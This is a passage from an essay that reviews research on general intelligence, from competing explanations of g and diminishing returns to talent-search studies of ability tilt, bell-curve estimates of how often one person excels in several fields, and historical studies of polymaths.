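Factor analysis of these tests would produce a strong g, although it would reflect only the overlap in the mental processes the tests use. If each test used only 20 of the processes, two tests would share 4 on average and correlate at 0.2.

The sampling model can also produce results like those of Johnson and colleagues. If two batteries each contain 15 tests, and every test uses 60 of the 100 processes, the batteries' total scores will correlate at about 0.96. Each battery draws on nearly all the processes, so both totals come close to measuring the sum of all 100.

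Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of g, raised three objections to sampling, which van der Maas and colleagues summarise:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, though they should use few processes.
- Some tests that seem unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning memory, correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
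- Brain damage sometimes harms one ability and leaves the rest intact, whereas losing processes that most tests use should harm most abilities a little.

These are good objections to random sampling from one large pool. They are weaker against the general idea that tests draw on overlapping processes, because a test that looks narrow may still use many processes, and the processes may come in clusters that brain damage can affect separately.

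**Mutualism.** Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities help each other grow. They give the example of short-term memory, which helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make the child's memory more efficient. They borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

Here x_i is the current level of ability i, and a_i sets how fast it grows. K_i is the level it would reach by itself, which could reflect biological limits, and M_ij is the amount of help it gets from ability j. The first term produces an S-shaped growth curve that levels off at K_i. The second adds the help from all the other abilities. Growth stops when

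x_i = K_i + Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it receives.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. In the first version, the abilities did not interact and their limits (K) were uncorrelated, and the final scores did not correlate. In the second, the abilities still did not interact, but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if they all came from one resource. The scores then correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. In the third, the limits were again uncorrelated, but each ability slightly boosted every other (M = 0.05). The scores again correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them just as well.

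A short calculation shows why this works. With 16 abilities and M = 0.05, solving the steady-state equation gives

x_i = (K_i + 0.2 ΣK) / 1.05

Each of a person's abilities therefore includes a share of the sum of all that person's limits, and this shared part makes the scores correlate at 0.51. Ability in one area produces ability in others in this model, so raising one limit by 1 unit raises the corresponding ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. Two people can also have the same overall level for different reasons, for example because one began with an excellent memory and the other with a gift for language.

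Not all the links have to be helpful. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that becoming an expert in chess may leave no time for other specialities. When they let the links vary so much that about a fifth were harmful, the correlations still averaged about 0.5, although they varied more. So positive correlations can coexist with trade-offs, as in the muscle-fibre model.

Mutualism also has difficulties. The more a test loads on g, the more heritable scores on it tend to be, and van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by adding weak genetic correlations between the limits on different abilities. They admit that this undermines the idea, since the model was meant to work with unrelated limits. They also chose the strength of the links between abilities for the simulation rather than estimating it from children's development.

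In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway also explain g by overlap in the processes that tests use, but they distinguish between types of process. Verbal tests use verbal processes and spatial tests use spatial ones, while nearly all tests also require executive processes, such as keeping attention on the task and holding information in mind. Tests from different areas correlate mainly because they share these executive processes.

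Executive processes can also act as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of a problem halfway through will fail it however good their spatial skills are. In a simplified model, the chance of solving an item is the chance that the person's executive processes are adequate for it multiplied by the chance that the relevant specific processes are. Suppose a person's verbal processes are adequate for 90 per cent of verbal items and their spatial processes for 60 per cent of spatial items. If their executive processes are adequate for only 40 per cent of items, they solve 36 per cent of the verbal items and 24 per cent of the spatial ones. If the executive figure is 95 per cent, they solve about 86 and 57 per cent. The gap grows from 12 points to nearly 29, although the specific abilities are the same.

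### Telling the explanations apart

Correlations from a single testing session cannot show which of these explanations is right, because several of them predict the same correlations. But they differ in what should happen when one ability improves.

| Explanation | If someone improves in one area | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One resource | Other areas improve only if the resource itself has increased | A long search finds no biological or mental quantity that matches g |
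| Sampling | Other areas improve to the extent that they use the same processes | Tests with little in common correlate as strongly as tests with much in common |
| Mutualism | Other areas improve as well, particularly during development | Lasting gains in one ability have no effect on the growth of others |
| Process overlap | Better executive processes help everywhere, better specific ones help only in their own area | Tests that make few executive demands correlate across areas as strongly as tests that make many |

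Studies of far transfer would give the most direct evidence. Researchers can also follow children to see whether those who start with larger vocabularies later improve faster in reasoning than their earlier reasoning scores would predict.

Studies of child development have only partly answered this question so far. Under mutualism, abilities should start out nearly unrelated and become more correlated as they interact. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants of 7 and 12 months in which tests correlated much less than they do in older children, as the model implies. But Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, found no such trend at school age. They analysed 17,979 American children who took tests of mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade.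 Loadings on g were substantial throughout and neither rose nor fell consistently. Mutualism can also fit this result, because somewhat stronger links between abilities in its equation make g appear very early and then stay stable. This makes the model hard to test with developmental trends.

The explanations also differ in how well they would support an argument from g to an all-round mind. If g reflects a single resource, increasing it should help with every task in the battery, and a designer might be able to increase the equivalent in a machine. Mutualism would support the argument even better if the mutual help extends from children's basic abilities to adults' advanced knowledge, because adding abilities would then raise the existing ones. If sampling is right, there may be nothing to increase except many separate processes. Under process overlap, better attention and working memory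 would remove a bottleneck, but each field would still need its own skills. None of the four explanations includes an estimate of how many fields one person could master.

### Do correlations weaken among abler people?

If executive processes are a bottleneck, abilities should correlate less among people with plenty of executive capacity. Spearman had long before found a similar pattern, with lower correlations among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs, and called it a law of diminishing returns. This matters for the joint-top claim because, if the pattern holds, a correlation from the whole population would overstate how closely abilities go together among the most able.

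*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and analysed their scores on seven other tests. The first component accounted for 43.6 per cent of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2 per cent among the high scorers. If the tests all correlated equally, the correlations would be about 0.34 and 0.26. Dividing the children by numerical or spatial ability instead gave differences of five to seven percentage points in the same direction.

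Reviews of the literature mostly agree. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that both the correlations between tests and their loadings on g fall as ability rises. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* meta-analysed the original scores of 42,207 children and adolescents from 29 of the representative samples that German test publishers use to set their norms. It modelled each test score as depending on both g and the square of g. The average coefficient on the squared term was −0.046 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.064 to −0.028).

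That number is easier to interpret as a slope. For a test with a loading of 0.7 at average ability, an extra standard deviation of g adds about 0.79 standard deviations to the score of someone one standard deviation below the mean, about 0.61 for someone one above, and about 0.52 for someone two above. General ability still helps able people in every area, but less than it helps people of lower ability. Bardach and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American children, where 26 of 34 squared terms were negative. Six did not differ reliably from zero, and the two positive ones both came from the first tests at the start of kindergarten.

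Some of this may be an artefact of measurement. If a test has few hard questions, able children all score near the maximum, so their scores vary little and cannot correlate much with anything, while weaker children's scores still spread out. Correlations would then fall with ability even if the abilities themselves were equally related at every level. A test with too few easy questions could produce the opposite trend. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013) showed that both the law and its reverse are easy to mimic, and noted that most of the evidence came from older methods. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the Law-of-Diminishing-Returns*, objected that supporting studies tended to compare people with IQs below 78 with everyone else, using tests that separated abler people poorly.

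The way researchers form the groups matters too. Selecting on one test narrows the range of scores in each group, and if it narrows one group more than the other, that alone will make their correlations differ. In *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, Arden and Plomin (2007) followed British twins tested at ages 7, 9 and 10. They tried to avoid problems of scale by converting the scores to a bell curve before dividing the children at the median. The first component was still larger in the lower half at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

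The German meta-analysis is the strongest evidence for a real effect because it combines representative samples with a model that does not require splitting people into arbitrary groups. But the model still treats equal steps in test scores as equal steps in ability, and the samples include only children and adolescents. A norming sample also contains very few people as able as leading scientists, so the curve provides little evidence about them. We need direct counts of how often the same person is at the top in several fields.

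### General ability and job performance

Tests would be more relevant to broad competence if they predicted how well people do real work. A 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, for many years the standard reference, put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in a 2022 reanalysis and explain why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

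The change comes from a correction for range restriction. When an employer hires only people with high scores, scores correlate less strongly with performance among those hired than they would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate how well the test works among applicants. The adjustment can be large when researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. But in about 80 per cent of studies, the people tested already had the job and were almost never hired on the basis of that test, so there is usually little restriction to correct. Earlier reviews had applied the large adjustment to all the studies.

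The estimate has since fallen further. Sackett and colleagues list an updated value of 0.23, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) reports 0.22 for data from the twenty-first century. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the test would be expected to perform at about the 85th percentile if the correlation is 0.51, but at about the 68th if it is 0.23. Some personnel psychologists think the revision goes too far, because leaving a correlation uncorrected when the amount of range restriction is unknown is also a judgement, and it lowers the result. Sackett and colleagues defend that choice as the conservative one. Even on their figures, the relation is positive on average, though it varies considerably between settings.

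Measures closer to the job now predict performance better than general ability does. Sackett and colleagues give 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job. General ability may still matter for expertise, since people with more of it may have acquired the knowledge faster. But once people have the knowledge, a direct test of it predicts their work better than a test of general ability. A test of job knowledge also applies to only one job, so a nurse's high score would be of little use in predicting whether the nurse could also work as an accountant.

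All these studies also measure each person in a single job, so they do not show how the same people would have done in other occupations, or whether anyone could be good at several at once. They do support a weak form of the correlation claim, that people who do well on general tests tend to do somewhat better at whatever work they do.

### Aptitude and expertise

The tests in a battery need little training. A person can learn the rules of a digit-span test in a minute, and Spearman measured each village child's sensitivity to pitch in fifteen minutes. Vocabulary and general-knowledge tests do measure learning, but they cover what most people have had a chance to pick up and leave out specialist vocabulary such as cardiology terms. Batteries therefore measure aptitude much more than professional expertise, which takes years to acquire.

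Learning makes abilities more specific even in primary school. When the children studied by Bardach and colleagues started kindergarten, differences in their mathematics scores reflected almost only g. By fourth grade, a factor specific to mathematics explained about 17 per cent of the variance (a loading of 0.41), while the loading on g had fallen only from 0.88 to 0.84. Specific abilities in reading and working memory grew similarly. In science, subject-specific ability made more difference to the scores of children with lower g, so specific knowledge could partly make up for lower general ability.

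Spearman had seen the same problem in data from students at Columbia University, whose marks in different subjects correlated less than his schoolboys' did. He argued that a university was the wrong place to look for natural correlations, because each student puts most of their energy into certain subjects. He preferred schools, where pupils meet every subject "on relatively equal terms". His choice made sense for studying aptitude, but experts have specialised far more than the Columbia students had. To test the capacity claim with a battery of this kind, researchers would need people who had trained seriously in every field the battery covered, and a representative sample of the population contains almost no such people.

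## How often the same person is at the top in several fields

If scores follow bell curves, we can use the correlation between two abilities to calculate how many people should be at the top in both before looking at any data on very gifted people. A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable starting point, because the 62 tasks that Erceg and colleagues studied had an average correlation of 0.41, and measurement error makes such figures somewhat too low.

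### What a correlation predicts for two fields

If scores in two fields, A and B, correlate at r, the best guess for someone z standard deviations above average in A is r × z standard deviations above average in B. At a correlation of 0.5, someone exactly at the cutoff for the top 1 per cent in A, which is 2.33 standard deviations above average, should score about 1.16 above average in B, roughly the 88th percentile. Actual scores in B vary around this guess with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.87, so about 9 per cent of people at the cutoff in A also reach the top 1 per cent in B. The chance is higher for people further above the cutoff, and averages 12.9 per cent across the whole top 1 per cent in A.

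The same calculation gives these results for other bars:

| Bar in both fields | Share of those at the top in A who are also at the top in B | Share if the fields were unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 32% | 10% | 3 |
| Top 1 per cent | 12.9% | 1% | 13 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 5.4% | 0.1% | 54 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.01% | 233 |

People at the top in both fields are far more common than chance would produce, and increasingly so as the bar rises. But they are a minority of those at the top in either field, and their share shrinks as the bar rises. This is because someone who just reaches the bar in field A has an expected score in field B that is below the bar by (1 − r) times the bar's height, where r is the correlation between the two fields. This shortfall grows as the bar rises, while the scatter around the expected score stays the same.

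The overlap depends heavily on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 27 per cent for the top 1 per cent and 10 per cent for the top 1 in 10,000. At 0.3, it is 5.6 per cent and 0.4 per cent respectively.

The best person at A out of eight billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. At a correlation of 0.5, their expected score in B would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, which is excellent, but around six million people would be better. A bell curve is unreliable that far out, but the example shows why a substantial correlation does not make the same person the best in both fields.

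The overlap at the top is this small even though nothing in the model makes one ability interfere with another.

### Several fields at once

For more than two fields, we can treat each score as a mixture of a part that a person brings to every field and a part specific to that field. If every pair of fields correlates at r, the share of people above a bar t in all k of them is

∫ φ(z) · Φ((√r·z − t)/√(1 − r))^k dz

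Here z is the person's level on the shared part, and φ(z) is how common that level is. The Φ term is the chance that someone at that level clears the bar in one field. The specific parts are independent, so raising this chance to the power k gives the chance of clearing the bar in all k fields. The integral then averages that chance over people at all levels.

Suppose r is 0.5 and the bar is the top 1 per cent. Someone two standard deviations above average on the shared part has about a 10 per cent chance of clearing the bar in any one field, but about a 1 in 100,000 chance of clearing it in all five. At three standard deviations, the chances are 39 per cent for one field and just under 1 per cent for all five. At four, they are 76 per cent and about 26 per cent. People in the top 1 per cent in five fields are therefore mostly people with an extremely high shared part.

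| Number of fields | People per million in the top 1 per cent in all of them | If the fields were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,294 | 100 |
| 3 | 366 | 1 |
| 4 | 149 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 9 | practically none |

Seventy-five people per million reach the top 1 per cent in all five fields. That is about 600,000 people worldwide, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Yet they are fewer than 1 in 500 of those who reach the top 1 per cent in at least one of the fields. Each additional field excludes a smaller proportion of the people who remain. Only 13 per cent of those who reach the top 1 per cent in one field also reach it in a second, but half of those who reach it in four also reach it in a fifth.

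These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption as well as the correlation. Two abilities that correlate at 0.5 across the whole population could be more or less closely related among the people at the very top. The studies of diminishing returns suggest they are less closely related among abler people, in which case the true overlap is smaller than calculated. The calculation also applies to aptitudes, not professional expertise.

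In *The number of exceptional people* (2025), Gignac made a similar calculation to estimate how often employers should expect to find candidates who are outstanding in intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Gignac simulated 20 million people with bell-curve scores on all three traits. The correlations, taken from earlier meta-analyses, were −0.03 between intelligence and conscientiousness, 0.07 between intelligence and emotional stability, and 0.42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability.

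About 16 per cent of the simulated people were at or above average on all three traits, and 0.94 per cent were at least one standard deviation above. Only 85 per million were at least two above, and one of the 20 million was at least three above. If the traits had been unrelated, about 12 per million would have been at least two standard deviations above average on all three, so even one substantial correlation made such people about seven times as common.

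Only one of Gignac's three traits is cognitive, so the figure of 85 people per million does not estimate how many people have several outstanding mental abilities. If three abilities all correlated at 0.5, about 1,400 people per million would be at least two standard deviations above average on all of them, roughly sixteen times as many. Gignac calls the simulated figures upper bounds because requiring more traits would lower them. That is right for employers who want all those traits, but 85 per million is much too low for mental abilities.

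### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

Testing these predictions at the top requires many people with very rare scores, and tests hard enough to tell them apart. The largest such project is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), a planned fifty-year study that the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It found participants through talent searches, in which children of about 12 or 13 who had scored in the top few per cent on ordinary school tests took the SAT, an American college entrance exam designed for people about five years older. Despite its name, the project was soon searching for verbal talent as well.

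The harder test matters because the top 1 per cent is a wide band. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that it contains more than a third of the whole range of ability, and that participants in the top quarter of that 1 per cent were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to earn doctorates, patents and high incomes more than 25 years later.

*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed up the project's most able group at about age 23. Before they turned 13, its 320 members had scored at least 700 in mathematics or at least 630 in verbal reasoning, either of which is a score reached by about 1 in 10,000 of their age group. The researchers sorted them into three groups by ability tilt. The high-math group scored more than one standard deviation higher in mathematics than in verbal reasoning, and the high-verbal group showed the opposite pattern.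 The high-flat group's two scores were within one standard deviation of each other.

| | High-math | High-verbal | High-flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 185 | 73 | 62 |
| Average mathematics score | 729 | 556 | 719 |
| Average verbal score | 473 | 660 | 632 |
| Took or planned a first degree in mathematics, engineering or physical science | 69% | 29% | 58% |
| Took or planned a first degree in humanities or arts | 8% | 42% | 23% |

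About four in five of these children had a clear tilt, but their weaker area was weak only compared with their stronger one. Lubinski and Benbow set the cutoffs for the top 1 in 200 of the age group at 500 in mathematics and 430 in verbal reasoning. The high-verbal group's average in mathematics and the high-math group's average in verbal reasoning were each above the cutoff for that subject. These results are good evidence for the correlation claim and evidence against a strong version of the joint-top claim.

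Almost anyone who cleared both bars would have been in the high-flat group, so at most about a fifth of the 320 cleared both. The true share was probably much smaller, because the high-flat group's average verbal score was only two points above the verbal bar.

### How much tilt comes from the admission rule

The project admitted children who were exceptional in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, which favours uneven profiles. A child with 700 in mathematics got in with any verbal score, but a child with 690 in mathematics and 620 in verbal reasoning did not, although few children in the country could have matched both scores.

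Lubinski and colleagues give enough information to estimate the effect. Among talent-search participants in general, mathematics scores averaged 430 (standard deviation 85), verbal scores averaged 370 (standard deviation 75), and the two correlated at about 0.55. If these scores follow bell curves and have no pattern beyond that correlation, the same definition of tilt would class about 71 per cent of all participants as flat.

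If a study admits only those who score at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning, the picture changes completely:

| | High-math | High-verbal | High-flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the model | 56% | 21% | 23% |
| Actual share of the 320 | 58% | 23% | 19% |

The admission rule and an ordinary correlation therefore explain nearly all of the difference between 71 per cent flat and 19 per cent flat, leaving little to attribute to a special tendency towards unevenness among the very gifted. If the project had instead admitted children on the sum of their two standard scores, the model predicts that about 71 per cent would have been flat, no matter how high the cutoff. The calculation is rough, because more scores fell above the two cutoffs than bell curves predict.

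The tilts are still real. A child with 729 in mathematics and 473 in verbal reasoning is much better at mathematics, although luck on the day of the test may account for some of the gap. But the high proportion of tilted children does not show that mathematical ability comes at the expense of verbal ability. The two scores correlated at +0.55 among talent-search participants in general. The averages and spreads of the three groups imply a correlation somewhere between −0.3 and −0.7 among the 320, which is negative because of how those children were selected.

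In 2016 Makel and colleagues followed up a second sample of 259 people from Duke University's Talent Identification Program, who had met the same cutoffs at the same age. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* reports that their different strengths again predicted how they developed, so the first result is unlikely to have been a fluke. But this program also admitted people who scored high in either area, so the proportion with a tilt has the same explanation as in the first sample.

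Some evidence suggests that tilt also increases with ability for other reasons. In a conference poster, *Tilt Increases at Higher Ability Levels*, Coyle, Minnigh and colleagues (2025) found that people with higher g had larger tilts, whether towards mathematics or verbal reasoning, on the SAT and a similar exam, the ACT. In the bell-curve model, the difference between two standard scores is unrelated to their sum, so something the model leaves out would have to cause this increase. Such an increase would fit the evidence that correlations weaken among more able people, and would make all-rounders at the very top somewhat rarer than the tables above suggest.

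### How low ceilings hide tilt

Counsellors of gifted students have long used the term "multipotentiality" for the idea that such students could succeed at almost anything, and so find it hard to choose a career. Lubinski and Benbow reject the idea. Citing their 1996 work with John Achter, they argue that it came largely from tests that were too easy. A student who gets nearly every question right in every subject seems equally good at all of them, because the tests can't measure differences in ability above their ceiling.

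The 320 participants show how strong this effect can be. About ten years after their SATs, many of them took the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American universities use for admission to graduate courses. Of the 125 who reported a quantitative score, 86 had the maximum of 800, and 26 of the 123 who reported a verbal score had the maximum on that part. Fourteen of the 122 with scores on all three parts had the maximum on every one, compared with a usual rate of about 1 in 5,000.

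Those fourteen may look like perfect all-rounders only because the exam could not separate the strongest candidates. About 1.7 per cent of all candidates got the maximum on the quantitative part, compared with 0.2 per cent on the verbal part. The best of 100,000 candidates in quantitative reasoning would have got the same quantitative score as someone who was just in the top 1 per cent.

Unequal ceilings can also create a false tilt. A candidate in the top 1 in 1,000 in both abilities would get 800 on both parts of the GRE. But those scores correspond to about the 98th percentile in quantitative reasoning and above the 99th in verbal reasoning, so the candidate would seem slightly better with words.

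Admitting people who are high in either area makes tilt more common in the sample than among equally able people in general. Test ceilings mostly work in the opposite direction, because tilt is less visible when a test is too easy. Lubinski and Benbow note that a number of participants reached the ceiling even on the SAT at age 12, so the tilts of the strongest mathematicians may be larger than their scores indicate.

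Lubinski and Benbow go further and say that multipotentiality "evaporates" once tests cover the full range of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability. They are right that few people are equally good at everything, but this is true at every level of ability. Two standard scores that correlate at 0.55 will differ noticeably in many people, and a flat profile across three scores is rarer still. The data do support multipotentiality in the sense of being good enough for many careers. Lubinski and Benbow themselves write that all of these participants surely had the ability to pursue any career they wished.

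### Does tilt predict people's fields?

The clearest finding from these studies is that people's strengths at 13 predict the fields in which they later achieve something. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes a follow-up of 2,409 SMPY participants in the top 1 per cent, 25 years after they took the SAT. Together they had earned 817 patents and published 93 books. Those stronger in mathematics had accomplished more in science and technology, and those stronger verbally had accomplished more in the humanities.

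Lubinski and colleagues found the same pattern by age 23 in the group of 320. Among awards and accomplishments that fit clearly into one area, the high-math group had 16 in science and technology and 5 in the humanities and arts, the high-verbal group had 7 and 13, and the high-flat group had 6 of each. These numbers are small, but the degrees in the earlier table show the same differences.

Part of the difference in degrees arises because men made up 91 per cent of the high-math group but 42 per cent of the high-verbal group, and men in the study were generally more likely than women to choose mathematics or physical science. Tilt still mattered among the men alone, since 72 per cent of the high-math group, 60 per cent of the high-flat group and 45 per cent of the high-verbal group took or planned degrees in those subjects. A smaller share of the high-verbal men, 32 per cent, chose the humanities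 and arts.

Tilt leaves most of the variation in people's careers unexplained. Lubinski and Benbow describe another SMPY sample of 563 people in the top 1 per cent who had also taken tests of spatial ability. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Among these 160, mathematics and verbal scores from age 13 accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variance in which of four kinds of achievement each person had, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.5 per cent. That is impressive for tests taken 35 years earlier, but it leaves 82 per cent to other factors, such as interests, opportunity and chance. People who published in science and technology tended to be high in all three abilities, so even a specialised achievement often went with broad talent.

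Some psychologists doubt that tilt is a useful quantity at all. A tilt score is one score minus another, so it says nothing about level. In an example from *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, someone with 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal reasoning has the same tilt as someone with 500 and 300. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, argue that correlations between tilt and other outcomes are only by-products of the correlations for the two original scores. With mathematics M, verbal ability V and an outcome Y, all in standard units, the correlation between tilt and the outcome is

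r(M − V, Y) = (r_MY − r_VY) / √(2(1 − r_MV))

Suppose success in engineering correlates at 0.4 with mathematical ability and at 0.2 with verbal ability, and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. Tilt towards mathematics then correlates with success at 0.2. But among people equally good at mathematics, verbal ability is unrelated to success, because its correlation with success comes entirely from its link with mathematical ability. A weak verbal score would not help anyone become a better engineer, although the correlation with tilt seems to suggest that it would.

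Researchers can avoid this problem by putting both abilities into the analysis separately, as *What's in a tilt?* (Ganzach, Sorjonen and Pazy, 2024) does for educational and economic success. If there were a real trade-off, then among people equally good at one ability, those better at the other would perform worse. The two scores together do predict people's fields, so this criticism does not refute the SMPY findings about careers, but that prediction does not support the idea that being uneven is itself an advantage.

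The high-math and high-flat groups allow a rough comparison of this kind. Their average mathematics scores were only ten points apart, but the high-flat group was much better verbally, and fewer of its members chose degrees in mathematics or physical science. This doesn't show that verbal ability made them worse at those subjects, because most people take one first degree, and someone with two strong options is less likely to choose either one than someone with only that option. Lubinski and colleagues also describe this as a choice, writing that people with tilted profiles are likely to "choose to develop unevenly".

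Interests also influence which field people choose. Lubinski and Benbow describe a study of 677 gifted young people, 12 per cent of whom became eminent by age 50. Their abilities and interests at 13 together predicted whether they became eminent in science and technology, in the humanities and social sciences, or elsewhere. Among another 714 students, at leading American graduate schools, those who later became leaders in science and technology had been more interested in those subjects, and less interested in others, than their fellow students. They also spent more time on their careers. An able person may therefore reach the top of only one field because of what they enjoy and how they spend their time, even if they could have reached a similar level in another.

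### What the follow-ups count

The later outcomes are remarkable, but most are reported only for the group as a whole. In a 2013 paper, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow followed up the same 320 people at age 38. Vanderbilt University (2014) lists their achievements, including 142 doctorates in academic subjects, medicine or law, 392 refereed publications in science and technology, 128 creative written works, more than 1,000 achievements in the fine arts, and 820 patents and contributions to software. This list does not show that individuals excelled in several fields, because 320 narrow specialists could produce the same one.

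A few people can also dominate such totals. Lubinski and Benbow mention one participant with 500 musical productions and another with 100 software contributions. Percentages are more informative. By their early forties at the latest, 44 per cent of the SMPY group and 37 per cent of the Duke group had doctorates, 15 and 9 per cent had at least one patent, and 3 and 2 per cent had written at least one book. These rates are far above those of the general population, but they do not show whether the same people had both patents and books.

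The method of classification can hide people who contribute to several fields. In the sample of 563, researchers put each of the 160 people with a publication or patent into one category. Thirty-two of them had both, and the researchers counted these people only under the field of their publications. Many of the 32 probably published and patented in the same field, but anyone who had made separate contributions in two fields would also have appeared as a specialist in one.

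## Polymaths and the breadth of top achievers

Biographies can fill part of this gap, because biographers usually record what a famous person did outside their main field. Psychologists have quantified these records for about a century. The number of eminent people they count as broad depends heavily on how much work in a second field they require.

*Versatility in Genius* (2021), a slide deck on the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's website, distinguishes versatility from polymathy. Versatile people have interests or abilities in more than one field, while polymaths have achieved eminence in more than one. Both are matters of degree. Shakespeare was eminent in poetry and drama, both branches of literature, while Goethe was eminent in literature and, to a lesser extent, in science.

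*A Statistical Study of Intra-Domain and Trans-Domain Polymathy among Nobel Laureates* (Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein, 2020) defines polymathy more loosely, as "the productive pursuit of multiple endeavors, simultaneously or serially, across a lifetime". A chemist who paints every weekend could meet that definition without being a good painter, so the capacity claim needs the stricter definition.

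### Eminent people in history

*The early mental traits of three hundred geniuses* (Cox, 1926) studied 301 creators and leaders born between 1450 and 1850, taken from the top of an existing list of eminent people. Raters estimated their IQs from biographical records. Two later studies measured breadth in the same people, and *Versatility in Genius* summarises both.

In 1931 a Stanford graduate student named White rated 300 of the most eminent people in Western history in 23 fields, leaving out the field that had made each person famous. The scale ran from −5 to +5, with zero for an average college student. Positive scores were far more common than negative ones, although soldiers, artists and musicians scored lower than the rest. The fields fell into four clusters, which White called scientific, literary, scholastic and administrative. The ratings support the correlation claim, since these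 people were mostly better than an average student at things they were not famous for, but that level is far below expertise.

Simonton returned to Cox's sample in 1976 with a stricter measure, which counted achievements instead of abilities. A person got one point for achievement in each major domain beyond their main one, and half a point for each extra accomplishment within a domain. Michelangelo, primarily a sculptor, scored 2, with half a point each for painting and architecture and one point for poetry. The average was 0.61, little more than the half point for one extra accomplishment within a person's own domain.

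People with higher scores tended to rank as more eminent, but the correlation was just 0.23. The relation was strong among the 109 leaders but not among the 192 creators. The scores also correlated at about 0.3 with estimated IQ. That correlation is hard to interpret because the raters had inferred IQ from biographies, so a biography with varied accomplishments could have raised both a person's score and their estimated IQ.

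The historian of science Frank Sulloway found a similar correlation, 0.24, between the eminence of 2,259 scientists and the number of fields in which they had made significant contributions. The relation was slightly J-shaped. Scientists who contributed to a moderate number of fields gained relatively little distinction from the extra ones, while a few with extremely broad records, such as Galileo and Newton, were among the most eminent. But breadth need not have caused the eminence. Someone who makes twenty discoveries is more likely than someone who makes two to have made one in a second field, and would probably be more famous even if all twenty were in the same field.

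The most useful count comes from a 1998 study by Cassandro of 2,102 creators born between 620 BC and AD 1800 who had entries in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Cassandro divided their work into seven domains: technology, science, philosophy, literature, musical composition, visual arts and performance. He found that 61 per cent were eminent in only one area, 15 per cent in several branches of one domain, and 24 per cent in more than one domain. Polymaths therefore make up 39 per cent of the sample if branches of the same domain count as separate fields, and 24 per cent if they do not.

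Even 24 per cent is about ten times the 2.3 per cent overlap that the bell-curve model predicted, at a correlation of 0.5, for people in the top 1 in 10,000 in one field. But the comparison is not quite fair. Someone needed only one achievement great enough for an encyclopaedia entry, which would then mention lesser ones. The creators could also succeed in any of six other domains, whereas the model allowed for only one other. And for much of the period, people drew no sharp line between science and philosophy.

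In 2010 Cassandro and Simonton scored 67 authors from the *Great Books of the Western World* on ten measures of versatility. Some measures counted only the labels biographers gave a person, such as "philosopher and mathematician", while others counted any relevant information in the biographical entry. The ten measures agreed closely, with a combined reliability of 0.91. So a looser definition changes the ranking of people by breadth very little, although it greatly increases the number who qualify as versatile.

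### Hobbies and smaller achievements

In 2008 the physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein and colleagues compared the hobbies of scientists at different levels of success. According to Priceonomics, average scientists were no more likely than the general public to have an artistic or craft hobby. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences were 1.7 times as likely as the average scientist to have one, members of Britain's Royal Society 1.9 times, and Nobel laureates 2.85 times.

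Part of this gradient may come from differences between the sources. According to Inside Science, the figures for average scientists came from a 1936 survey of members of the scientific society Sigma Xi, those for the public from a 1982 government survey, and those for the prizewinners from biographies and obituaries. Root-Bernstein cautioned that these data were collected at different times and by different methods. A long obituary of a Nobel laureate will probably mention that the laureate played the violin, while a busy scientist might leave such a hobby off a questionnaire. Comparing laureates with academy members is safer because both sets of figures rely on biographical sources, and the ratio between them is only about 1.5 to 1.7. Even that ratio may be inflated, because laureates have the longest biographies.

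If the gradient is real, people who are more eminent in one field tend to have wider interests. The gradient does not show that laureates were good at their hobbies, and few of them were eminent in the arts.

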